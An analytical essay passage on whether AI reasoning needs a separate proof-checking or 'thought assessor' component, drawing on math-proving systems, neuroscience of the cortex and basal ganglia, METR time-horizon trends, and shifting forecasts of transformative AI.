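Several recent systems for mathematics separate generating a proof from checking it, much like Harth's thought generator and thought assessor. In most of them, the checker is another language model or the same one in a different role.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (DeepSeek, 2025) presents a single model that both writes and checks proofs. DeepSeek trained a language model to find faults in written proofs, then rewarded the proof writer for finding and fixing such faults before it finished. A further check, called meta-verification, catches cases where the verifier reports a fault that isn't there. As the proofs became harder to judge, DeepSeek used more computation to check them and trained the verifier further on the results, without human markers. Training alternated between writing and checking, so that each skill helped improve the other.

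Google DeepMind's Aletheia applies the same idea to research problems. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes it as an agent built on Gemini Deep Think that writes a solution, checks it, corrects it and repeats until the result seems reliable. It looks up theorems on the web to avoid inventing them, and uses outside programs for complicated expressions. The workflow and tools are separate from Gemini Deep Think, which supplies the reasoning.

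*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) introduces Rethlas, a system in which one agent writes proofs and another accepts them or returns comments. A third agent, Archon, then translates the accepted proof into Lean and fills any gaps. This combines a fallible checker that can comment on an ordinary written argument with an exact one, Lean, that accepts only complete formal steps. *MechMath* (2026) cites a pipeline by Huang and Yang that reached gold level on the 2025 olympiad problems through repeated verification and refinement. Huang and Yang call it "model-agnostic", meaning it doesn't depend on one particular model.

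A checker built from the model that wrote a proof may miss that model's errors. Suppose a model writes 100 proofs, of which 10 are right, and its checker accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The checker will accept 9 right proofs and 9 wrong ones. A second checker with the same accuracy would reduce these to about 8 right proofs and 1 wrong one if its mistakes were unrelated to the first checker's, but would accept all 18 if it made the same mistakes. An independently designed checker could therefore be useful even if it is no more accurate.

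*MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on filling in Sudoku grids from pictures, changing only the feedback it received. Of 200 puzzles, the model solved 45 when told only whether its grid was valid, and 73 when given feedback from a MaxSAT solver, a program that finds how to satisfy as many constraints as possible. The solver's feedback clearly helped, but it relies on an exact encoding of the rules of Sudoku, and nothing comparable exists for most questions.

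HRM, one of the small puzzle networks, learns when to stop revising its answer. ARC Prize found that this changed the score by only a few percentage points compared with always making 16 rounds of revision. Learning when to stop seems to help more when there are several answers to choose from. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that one group ran several copies of a network, took the answer from whichever stopped first, and solved 97% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles.

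### Necessary, but not a new architecture?

Supporters of specialised design can find much encouragement here. Developers who wanted reliable proofs kept adding an explicit checking stage, which suggests that a single pass of generation wasn't enough. DeepSeek also had to train its model to judge proofs, because rewarding correct final answers had not taught this well enough. Judging looks like a distinct skill that needs its own training signal, as Harth supposed.

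Proponents of the one-mechanism view can reply that none of this required a new kind of network. The same weights can write a proof and assess it, given suitable training or a different prompt. Even in Davis and colleagues' purpose-built Sudoku solver, the network that makes the deductions also detects contradictions, through one extra output. If an assessor is just a language model trained on a different task, laboratories can build one in months, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* appeared only nine months after Harth's post.

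The second reading fits these systems better, at least for mathematics. This doesn't show that a checker with the same weights is as good as one designed for the purpose. To test that, researchers would have to keep the proof writer and the amount of computation fixed while comparing no checker, a checker with the writer's own weights, a separately trained copy, and a network with a different architecture. If the network with a different architecture kept doing best, that would support Harth's claim about architecture.

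### When a scaffold counts

Scaffolds, the software built around a model, make the dispute harder to settle because either side can cite their results as evidence. Which side a result supports depends on how much of the reasoning the scaffold supplies. A scaffold that preserves the model's own reasoning, condenses its history or runs it twice in different roles supplies almost none, so its success supports the one-mechanism view. Such scaffolds work for any subject. Strands Agents, which offers a general toolkit for agents, reports 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5, compared with a published score of 30.16%.

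Lean and the MaxSAT solver, by contrast, take over part of the judging and follow exact rules that people wrote, so a system that can't succeed without them does rely on specialised design. Human advice lies in between. Rethlas's proof writer has a set of skills modelled on how mathematicians work, such as constructing toy examples, and Gemini received hints for the olympiad. This is built-in human knowledge of the kind Sutton advises against, but it takes the form of text that a general model can use or ignore.

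Purpose-built systems and general models are hardest to tell apart when a model writes its own tools. According to ARC Prize, a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python won first prize in a 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3. People designed the harness, but the model writes the code for each game. GPT-6 Astra's maze programs are a stronger example, since they are purpose-built components that a general model designed during the task. Specialised parts can therefore be useful even if developers did not invent them in advance.

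A scaffold may also matter only until models improve. In 2025, a custom system built on Grok 4 scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, while Grok 4 alone scored 16.0% and HRM 2%. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8%, according to the ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

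## What the human brain shows

Both sides also appeal to the human brain, which can work on a single problem for years. In the discussion under *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, the commenter who saw little difference between 3 steps and 1,000 thought it unlikely that the brain has "tons of specialized architecture" for organising long reasoning. Harth replied that this was probably a crux. Harth believes the brain does have such architecture, and would not otherwise expect assessing thoughts to be so difficult. Another commenter thought the specialised part was "pretty minimal" and that humans succeeded mostly through the bitter lesson applied to biology, plus a talent for using tools.

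### One circuit, repeated

The case for a simple design starts with the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that handles most complex thought. In the 1950s, the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle lowered fine electrodes into the cortex of cats. When an electrode went straight down, nearly all the cells it passed responded to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin, but when it went in at 45 degrees, the patch gradually shifted. He concluded that the cells form vertical columns up to half a millimetre wide.

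By 1978 Mountcastle had turned his work on cortical columns into a theory of the whole cortex, as Haueis (2016) recounts in *The life of the cortical column*. In this theory, every column does the same kind of processing, and areas differ only in what they receive and where they send it. Mountcastle wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex". If he was right, the circuit that recognises a face could also judge an argument, given the right inputs and practice.

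Experiments on rewired animals support part of this. Researchers redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the brain area that normally processes sound, and it developed cells that respond to lines at particular angles, much as visual cortex does. *The brain as a universal learning machine* cites this result, along with evidence that visual areas in blind people can learn to interpret echoes, as part of a decisive case against complex innate circuitry in the cortex. A critic objected that the same areas specialise in the same tasks in most people, and even across species.

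Reading shows that this consistency doesn't have to be innate. Literate people have a small region for written words in roughly the same place in the left hemisphere, but writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a reading area. The region probably develops there because that part of the cortex is already connected to areas for vision and speech. So the cortex can learn a specialised function, though innate wiring influences where that function develops.

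According to Haueis, most neuroscientists now dispute the strong form of Mountcastle's theory, that the cortex consists of uniform columns, and some species lack columns but have the abilities that columns were supposed to explain. Many areas also depart from the standard six layers, according to *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit*. A looser idea has lasted better, that a pattern of local wiring described in *The fractal brain* seems to recur all over the cortex, whatever the area does. It is still an open question whether the same pattern holds across species, according to *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*.

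### A scaled-up primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel approached the question by counting cells. She breaks brain tissue down into a suspension of loose nuclei, which are easier to count than cells in a slice. In her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she reports that the human brain has 86 billion neurons, about as many as expected in a primate brain of that size.

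Ten times as many neurons make a rodent's brain about 35 times heavier, but a primate's only 10 or 11 times heavier. A rodent brain that weighed 1.5 kg, as a human brain does, would have only 12 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel predicted that a chimpanzee would have 28 billion, a third of the human number, and suggested that the human advantage may come simply from having more neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that the human ratio of cortical neurons to neurons in the rest of the brain is normal for a primate, and not the highest.

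This looks like what AI developers do when they enlarge a network without redesigning it. But the number of neurons can't be the whole explanation. Herculano-Houzel's group later counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human total, though nearly all were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Another group estimated that long-finned pilot whales have almost twice as many neurons in the cortex as people do. Neuron counts also don't measure how neurons connect, which is what Harth's claim is about.

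The human brain has also grown unevenly since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that Broca's area, which is important for speech, and the front of the insula, a fold deep in the cortex, are six times larger in humans than in chimpanzees. The main areas for vision, touch and movement are about the same size in both species.

The share of cortical neurons in the human prefrontal cortex, the region most associated with planning, depends on where its border is drawn. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* counts only the cortex in front of the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two hemispheres, and finds 7.6% of cortical neurons there, close to the 8% in comparable areas of a mouse. A wider definition, which includes areas that prepare movements, gives about 29%. *The prefrontal cortex* reports that the region expanded dramatically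 in humans, but mostly at the very front, and that the rest resembles the same region in other primates.

### What seven million years can rule out

Humans and chimpanzees split about six or seven million years ago, which leaves little time for a complicated new organ of reasoning to evolve. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, adds that the plan for the whole brain has to fit in a small genome. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, far too little to list the brain's trillions of connections individually.

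Both points count against an elaborate assessor that only humans have, but not against an old one. If apes, or all mammals, share a part that judges possible actions, evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine it, and humans may simply have more cortex for it to work with. A special part also doesn't need a long description. PPO adds a second network to predict rewards, but the code for it is short because training fills in the weights. A genome could likewise specify a separate assessor in outline and leave the details to experience.

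### Loops and learned assessors

The best anatomical candidate for such a part is a set of loops between the frontal cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. In the standard account, the cortex sends a possible action to the striatum, the main entry point to the basal ganglia, and signals then pass through further structures to the thalamus, which connects back to the cortex. The output of the basal ganglia normally inhibits the thalamus, and reducing that inhibition lets one action go ahead while others stay blocked. Dopamine adjusts the connections when an outcome is better or worse than expected.

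Some basal ganglia loops run through brain areas for planning rather than movement, so they might select thoughts the way other loops select movements. This closely resembles a generator with a separate assessor. But lampreys, whose ancestors split from ours about 500 million years ago, have basal ganglia with the same basic design, so the loops can't by themselves explain why people can do mathematics.

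Another hint comes from patients with damage low in the frontal lobes, some of whom confabulate, meaning they fluently describe events that never happened and don't notice anything wrong. They can still produce plausible thoughts but have trouble rejecting false ones. These patients resemble Harth's model more closely than a tired person does, although their errors involve memories more than arguments.

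Byrnes offers a fuller theory in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of its volume and includes the cortex and striatum, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem's output is useless at first and improves with experience. The steering subsystem, which is largely innate, controls some reactions directly, such as a mouse fleeing a dark shape expanding overhead, and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals. A squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to seek status partly because their steering subsystems reward different things.

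The brain's innate steering subsystem has no concept of a scientist, yet people can feel ashamed of a mistake made in front of a scientist they admire. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes's explanation, in which circuits he calls thought assessors, probably in and around the striatum, learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions. Once an assessor has learned which thoughts tend to come before a reaction, those thoughts can trigger the reaction. Byrnes expects there to be hundreds or thousands of assessors, with one predicting how rewarding a thought is overall and others predicting reactions such as goosebumps or crying.

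Some biology fits the theory. In mice, a disproportionate number of distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes expects most of the innate detail to be. Young songbirds practise by judging their singing against a memory of an older bird's song, and their dopamine neurons respond according to how close each note comes. These error signals fade when a bird sings to a potential mate, so birds can reduce this self-evaluation. But Asterisk says the theory's details are far from validated, and in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 6. Big picture of motivation* Byrnes distinguishes his account from any neuroscience consensus.

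Even if Byrnes is right, his theory only partly supports Harth. The assessors Byrnes describes are learned, and the innate part is the system that trains them. Most of them predict feelings and bodily reactions rather than whether one step of a proof follows from the previous one. The most relevant assessor is the one that predicts overall reward, since a person may drop a bad idea because it starts to feel unpromising. But that assessor closely resembles a value function, which developers already know how to train. Language models also have a rough equivalent of the innate training system outside the network, in the programs that mark their answers and the people who choose their training data.

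### Reasoning outside the language areas

Another argument for specialisation is based on where reasoning happens in the brain. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko finds each person's language areas by scanning their brain while they read sentences and then strings of nonsense words. The areas that respond more to the sentences respond little when the same person does arithmetic or solves logic problems. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still calculate and play chess.

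Some frontal and parietal areas of the brain become more active as almost any task gets harder. John Duncan, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, calls them the multiple-demand network. Damage to this network tends to lower people's scores on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and greater damage tends to lower them more.

This is a reason not to assume that a system that has mastered language has also learned to reason, and GPT-3 is a good example. But language models differ from the brain's language areas. They learn from text that people wrote using their whole brains, and they predict the next line of a calculation better if they can do the calculation. The multiple-demand network is also a poor match for Harth's assessor, because it consists of cortex and seems to help with all parts of a hard task, including coming up with ideas. One could just as well cite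 it as evidence that a single general-purpose system does most of our reasoning.

### A simple brain that language models don't resemble

Evidence that the brain uses one uniform learning algorithm doesn't necessarily favour language models. Byrnes is the clearest example of someone who accepts that uniformity but doubts language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* he calls the cortex a "more-or-less" uniform learning algorithm, with about 100 million repeating units, and considers it the secret of human intelligence. He points out that humans invented farming, science and rockets with one brain design, though none of these has much to do with life on the African savannah. Yet he expects language models never to reach superintelligence, because he thinks they use the wrong algorithm and compensate with vast amounts of computation and engineering.

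Nobody knows what the cortical algorithm is. Dozens of theories disagree about what the cortex's layers do, and none has led to a practically useful simulation. In 2025 Byrnes considered the objection that somebody would already have found such a powerful algorithm, and replied that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a million-dollar prize. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026. Byrnes's point still holds, because a proof can exist long before anyone finds it. But Claude's share in the work makes it harder to believe his prediction that language models will help find the new algorithm only as ordinary research tools do.

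A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* who had worked on models of the basal ganglia drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same anatomy, suggesting that language models might already have a fair equivalent of the cortex and lack everything beneath it. AGI would then look like "some extra stuff stapled to an LLM". On this view, AI would need specialised parts, as the brain does, but adding them might not take long.

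### Built in or learned

Specialised parts can also form in a network without anyone designing them. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied Fedorenko's method to 18 language models. They picked out the units that responded most strongly to sentences compared with nonsense. Some units would top this ranking even if none were specialised, so they tested the selected units by switching them off. This badly damaged the models' language, whereas switching off random units did not.

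Researchers found units specialised in reasoning or in understanding other people in some models, but the results varied greatly between models. Training therefore seems to produce a reasoning network less reliably than a language network. These units are ordinary parts of a transformer, so they show that training can make such parts specialise, but not that it can reproduce a circuit with quite different wiring, such as a loop through the basal ganglia.

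Some of the reasons animals evolved innate behaviours and rewards may not apply to language models. A mouse can't learn to flee from birds by trial and error, because its first error may kill it. An animal also has only one lifetime in which to learn, so innate rewards that direct it towards useful things save time. A model can fail millions of times at no risk to itself. Where developers can supply plenty of feedback, as in mathematics, it may learn what an animal would have to inherit. Built-in guidance could matter more where feedback is scarce, and Harth expects models to struggle in those fields. However, evolution never selected people for choosing between philosophical theories, so they must learn much of that judgement too.

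All this makes the brain weak evidence for either side. It shows that good judgement is possible on about 25 watts, and it gives researchers ideas to try, such as richer training signals. It can't show that a transformer couldn't reach the same ability another way, just as birds did not show that aeroplanes needed to flap their wings. Harth made a similar concession in the original post, while arguing that there is no particular reason to expect a sudden jump in AI's sequential reasoning. Humans do it differently, Harth wrote, "so comparisons to the brain are just not informative". If that is right, the brain's specialisation is also weaker evidence of a long wait for AI.

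## What each view implies for timelines, and how the forecasts have fared

Neither view implies a particular date for transformative AI. A simple mechanism could stop producing gains next year, and someone could find a missing component just as soon. The timeline depends on whether the mechanism keeps scaling, reaches a limit, or has to be replaced by a new design.

### If the mechanism keeps scaling

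If developers can keep scaling step-by-step reasoning, the obvious forecast extends the trend in time horizons. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in autumn 2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in autumn 2028.

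It is much less clear what horizon would be long enough to matter. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, wanted to know when a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It chose a horizon that seemed to match that point and extended METR's trend to it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon is right, or whether any finite horizon is, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend will speed up.

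The choice is partly subjective. In the spring of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, cut his requirement from three years to one (at 80% success) because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

### If the mechanism runs out

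The base model may limit what reinforcement learning can bring out, and so may cost. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of developers' computing spending.

Gains from reinforcement learning can slow once its share of computing stops rising. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing for reinforcement learning brings the same gain. A developer's total computing power grows fourfold in a year, and the developer also raises reinforcement learning's share of it from 1% to 10%. Reinforcement learning then gets 40 times as much computing as before. Once the share can't rise any further, computing for reinforcement learning grows only fourfold a year, and the yearly gain falls by more than 60%.

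METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year, so the predicted slowdown hasn't appeared yet, though a trend line fitted over a long period can hide a recent change. If growth did return to threefold a year, models would reach a time horizon of one working year in late 2030, about two years later than on the faster trend, so a slowdown this mild would delay transformative AI but not prevent it.

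Other work on the returns to training is also fairly discouraging. Ord estimated in 2025, from OpenAI's published charts, that computing for reinforcement learning must grow about 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in thinking time. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which introduced a training recipe called ScaleRL, fitted training runs to S-shaped curves, on which the score rises quickly and then flattens as it approaches a ceiling. Some recipes had higher ceilings than others, while many smaller changes mainly affected how fast a model approached its ceiling. The ceiling found for one recipe and one base model therefore does not limit the whole field.

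*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) applies a similar idea to METR's trend. It divides progress into a base curve and a reasoning curve, each of which eventually levels off. If one curve starts to climb as the other flattens, their total can look like steady exponential growth for years. The fast growth since 2024 could then be the steep part of the reasoning curve, and it would end unless another source of growth replaced it.

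OpenAI has since published the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how well they predict text they were not trained on. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after the base model was finished. But the base models began improving again with GPT-5.3, and were far better by GPT-6.2.

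The flat period fits the two-curve model well, but the later rise means that a curve can climb again after levelling off. It also makes the long horizons of 2026 weaker evidence for the one-mechanism view than those of 2025, because some of the recent gains probably come from better base models. However, OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of text for the test, and Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI made the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

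### If transformative AI needs a new design

People who think language models lack an essential part usually expect a long wait. The wait will be long only if the part is hard to find, and the search could be short if companies spend heavily on it or existing models help.

The specialised-design view implies long timelines mainly for someone who also thinks that a shortage of good ideas, rather than of labour, slows the search for the right design. Suppose human researchers would need ten years to find a working thought assessor, with one year spent having ideas and nine spent building and testing them. If AI makes the building and testing ten times faster, the search takes 1.9 years, even if the AI never has an original idea. If having ideas takes five of the ten years, the same help cuts the search only to 5.5 years.

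METR has tested models on a small version of this kind of work, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed roughly 16 hours, costing about $2,500, for each 1% improvement in speed, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a highly optimised record. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found improvements of about 1% and 1.5% that held up, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found none.

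The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original. That roughly fits an assistant that speeds up testing more than invention. However, the best models in the test are several months old, and shaving seconds off a well-known training run leaves little room for originality.

Experiments also need computing power, and AI can't speed up a test that has to wait for processors. A new architecture may show its advantage only at large scale, so testing it could take far more computing power than testing a small change to NanoGPT.

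### Two forecasts from February 2025

Harth argued for long timelines in February 2025 and debated a critic in the comments. Harth thought naively extrapolating the previous year's progress gave a timeline of about 15 years. The critic asked for more concrete predictions and offered some.

The critic estimated that AI could do mathematics tasks that take people about 30 minutes and software tasks that take about an hour, and thought these lengths were doubling roughly every four months. At a more cautious six months per doubling, AI would progress from 30-minute to 64-hour mathematics tasks in seven doublings, or 3.5 years. The critic guessed that things might get "pretty close to getting crazy" around then, but expected progress to take longer than the trend suggested, with a median estimate of about seven years to AGI in a strong sense.

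Harth replied that no fixed doubling time was plausible, because only the generation of thoughts was improving exponentially. Harth expected models to gain perhaps one more reliable step at a regular interval. At one step every three months, going from 4 steps to 8 would take a year, and going from 8 to 16 would take two. Task length, measured in human time, could grow somewhat faster than the number of steps, since people need more than twice the time for twice the steps, but each doubling should still take longer than the one before.

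METR published its first measurements a month later. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks to estimate models' time horizons. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. From one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is 4.75 doublings in 20 months:

$$\frac{20}{\log_2 27} \approx 4.2 \text{ months per doubling}$$

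With a starting horizon of one hour, the critic's doubling time of four to six months predicts a horizon of 10 to 32 hours by then. The measured horizon of 27 hours is close to the top of that range.

Harth's prediction looks much worse on this measure. METR (2026) revised its estimates in January, putting the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. In November, METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, on a different set of tasks. If models were gaining steps at a constant rate, the doubling time should have been getting longer, but the recent figures are still far shorter than the long-run average.

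The critic also gave a 25% chance that AI would substantially speed up AI research (twofold, for example) by June 2027, and a 50% chance by January 2031. METR estimates that something close to this had happened at Anthropic by October 2026. The person arguing for short timelines had also expected less progress than occurred.

Another of the critic's tests has a mixed result. The critic would have moved towards longer timelines if, within three to five years, AI couldn't complete 70% of realistic software tasks that take good engineers eight hours. The curve Hamilton fitted to METR's earlier data implies that a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed on about 72% of eight-hour tasks. But the critic wanted tasks that resembled real jobs, and on those the models are well short of 70%. OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of its own four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October.

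Harth's 15 years from 2025 don't end until 2040, and Harth has always denied that METR's tasks measure the right ability. Another sceptic lost a bet when METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.6, and now thinks very short timelines are more likely than not. They had earlier admitted to underestimating how far reasoning models could scale, though they noted that models had not yet produced very convincing original insights.

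### How firm the trend is

The 4.2-month doubling time is calculated from two uncertain numbers. METR's 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting point, runs from 32 to 106 minutes. Using those values gives a doubling time between 3.5 and 5.1 months, so the difference between 4.2 and METR's fitted 3.6 is not meaningful. The end point is probably more uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, wide enough that an apparent speed-up could be noise.

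METR also changed its tasks between estimates. The January revision increased the total from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate hardly moved, but GPT-5's rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Those changes steepened the trend without any model improving. The November update added tasks far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America, so the 27-hour figure comes from a different test than the original one-hour figure. METR needed the new tasks because the best models could already do nearly everything in the old set.

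METR also timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January set and estimated the times for the rest. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR did time were a very small and biased sample of its staff's peers. If they took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error were proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones, which is possible because most of the long times are estimates.

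Witkin also objects to the kind of task METR uses. METR acknowledges that a program can score all of its original tasks, that none involve working with other agents, and that few penalise mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. On the specialised-design view, models should do well under these conditions, so even a perfectly measured trend would be weak evidence of how they handle hard judgement.

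### Benchmarks and office work

Companies have begun to publish how often AI succeeds at their own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these data to argue that the popular charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR's 80% trend, extended using models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (which merges many benchmarks into one scale), gives task lengths 33 times longer than the OpenAI estimate and 41 times longer than the Google one.

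Part of the gap comes from different ways of measuring task length. METR times a generally skilled person who is new to the task, while an expert inside the company can be up to ten times faster. Naam mentions this but argues that a large gap remains. He also thinks OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than METR's trend predicts.

OpenAI's success rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks allow a rough check. In March, doubling the length of a task halved the odds of success, but in October it cut them by only 37%. If the same pattern holds for shorter tasks, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. That is very close to Naam's estimate, although two figures per month are little data for fitting a curve.

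The choice of measure therefore makes an enormous difference to a forecast. This table extends each trend until it reaches a working year of 2,000 hours:

| Measure | Level in autumn 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | 27 hours | 3.6 months | Autumn 2028 |
| METR's tasks, 50% success, at the pace before 2024 | 27 hours | 7.6 months | Late 2030 |
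| OpenAI's own tasks, 50% success | 2.2 hours | 5 months | Late 2030 |
| OpenAI's own tasks, 80% success | 16 minutes | 19 months | About 2046 |

The last row is the least reliable, because a small error in a slow growth rate changes the date by many years. OpenAI's employees may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But the row shows that long timelines can be consistent with the data.

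Which row matters depends partly on whether models can learn to judge their own work. If a program can easily check the result, a 50% success rate is often enough, because the agent can try again. If a person has to check every result, or if nobody can tell a good result from a bad one, reliability on the first attempt matters much more. Someone who expects models to learn this judgement can reasonably use the 50% rows, while someone who shares Harth's doubts has more reason to use the last row.

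### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest new argument for short timelines is about the speed of research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to staff, training data and the results of unreleased models. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) on November 5.

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the rate of improvement rose 1.9-fold on the company's own benchmark index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause this, and attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Staff told METR that they mainly use the models as assistants,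 and that fully autonomous contributions are still less important.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the overall pace would require a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study. Capability grows through extra computing power, at a rate $h$, and through better methods, at a rate $s$. If $h$ stays the same while the total doubles, progress on methods must speed up by a factor of

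$$x = \frac{2(h+s) - h}{s} = 2 + \frac{h}{s}$$

This factor, $x$, is 2.5 if computing contributes half as much as methods, and 3 if they contribute equally. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty in METR's estimate. Better methods require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so labour must increase by a factor of $x^2$, or 4 to 9. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that labour must increase about 10 times.

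In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a similar estimate, that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considers those polls very weak evidence, so the agreement adds little support. Cotra's result also depends heavily on the square-root assumption. If labour mattered more than computing power, a much smaller increase would be enough.

The acceleration could be smaller than METR thinks. dprkay (2026) replotted the published points in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that they also fit a single large jump, when Anthropic introduced its bigger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a jump alone could explain the public models' results, but says that the unreleased models rule this out. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster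 growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the increase. METR adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says the report "is missing too much". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say exactly how much.

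Nearly all of this concerns speed rather than mechanism. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so a doubling there could occur with little progress on judgement. To learn about the mechanism, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic's researchers changed. If they mostly found better ways to run the same kind of training, that would support the one-mechanism view, whereas adding a new component would support specialised design. The published results don't distinguish between the two.

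The findings matter more for how long it would take to find a new design. If AI multiplies research labour by ten, a search that would have taken decades could take a few years, even with computing power as a bottleneck. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind several times during the study.

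### Forecasts since the METR report

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They define this as the point at which a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

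The group has changed its mind before. The group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI automating its own research and reaching superintelligence in 2027, though Kokotajlo's own forecast was somewhat later. By the end of 2025, he expected the main milestones around 2030 and the group's model put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In 2026 the dates moved earlier:

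| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence (scenario) | Late 2027 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence (model) | 2034 |
| April 2026 | AI that can replace a company's programmers | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all authors) |

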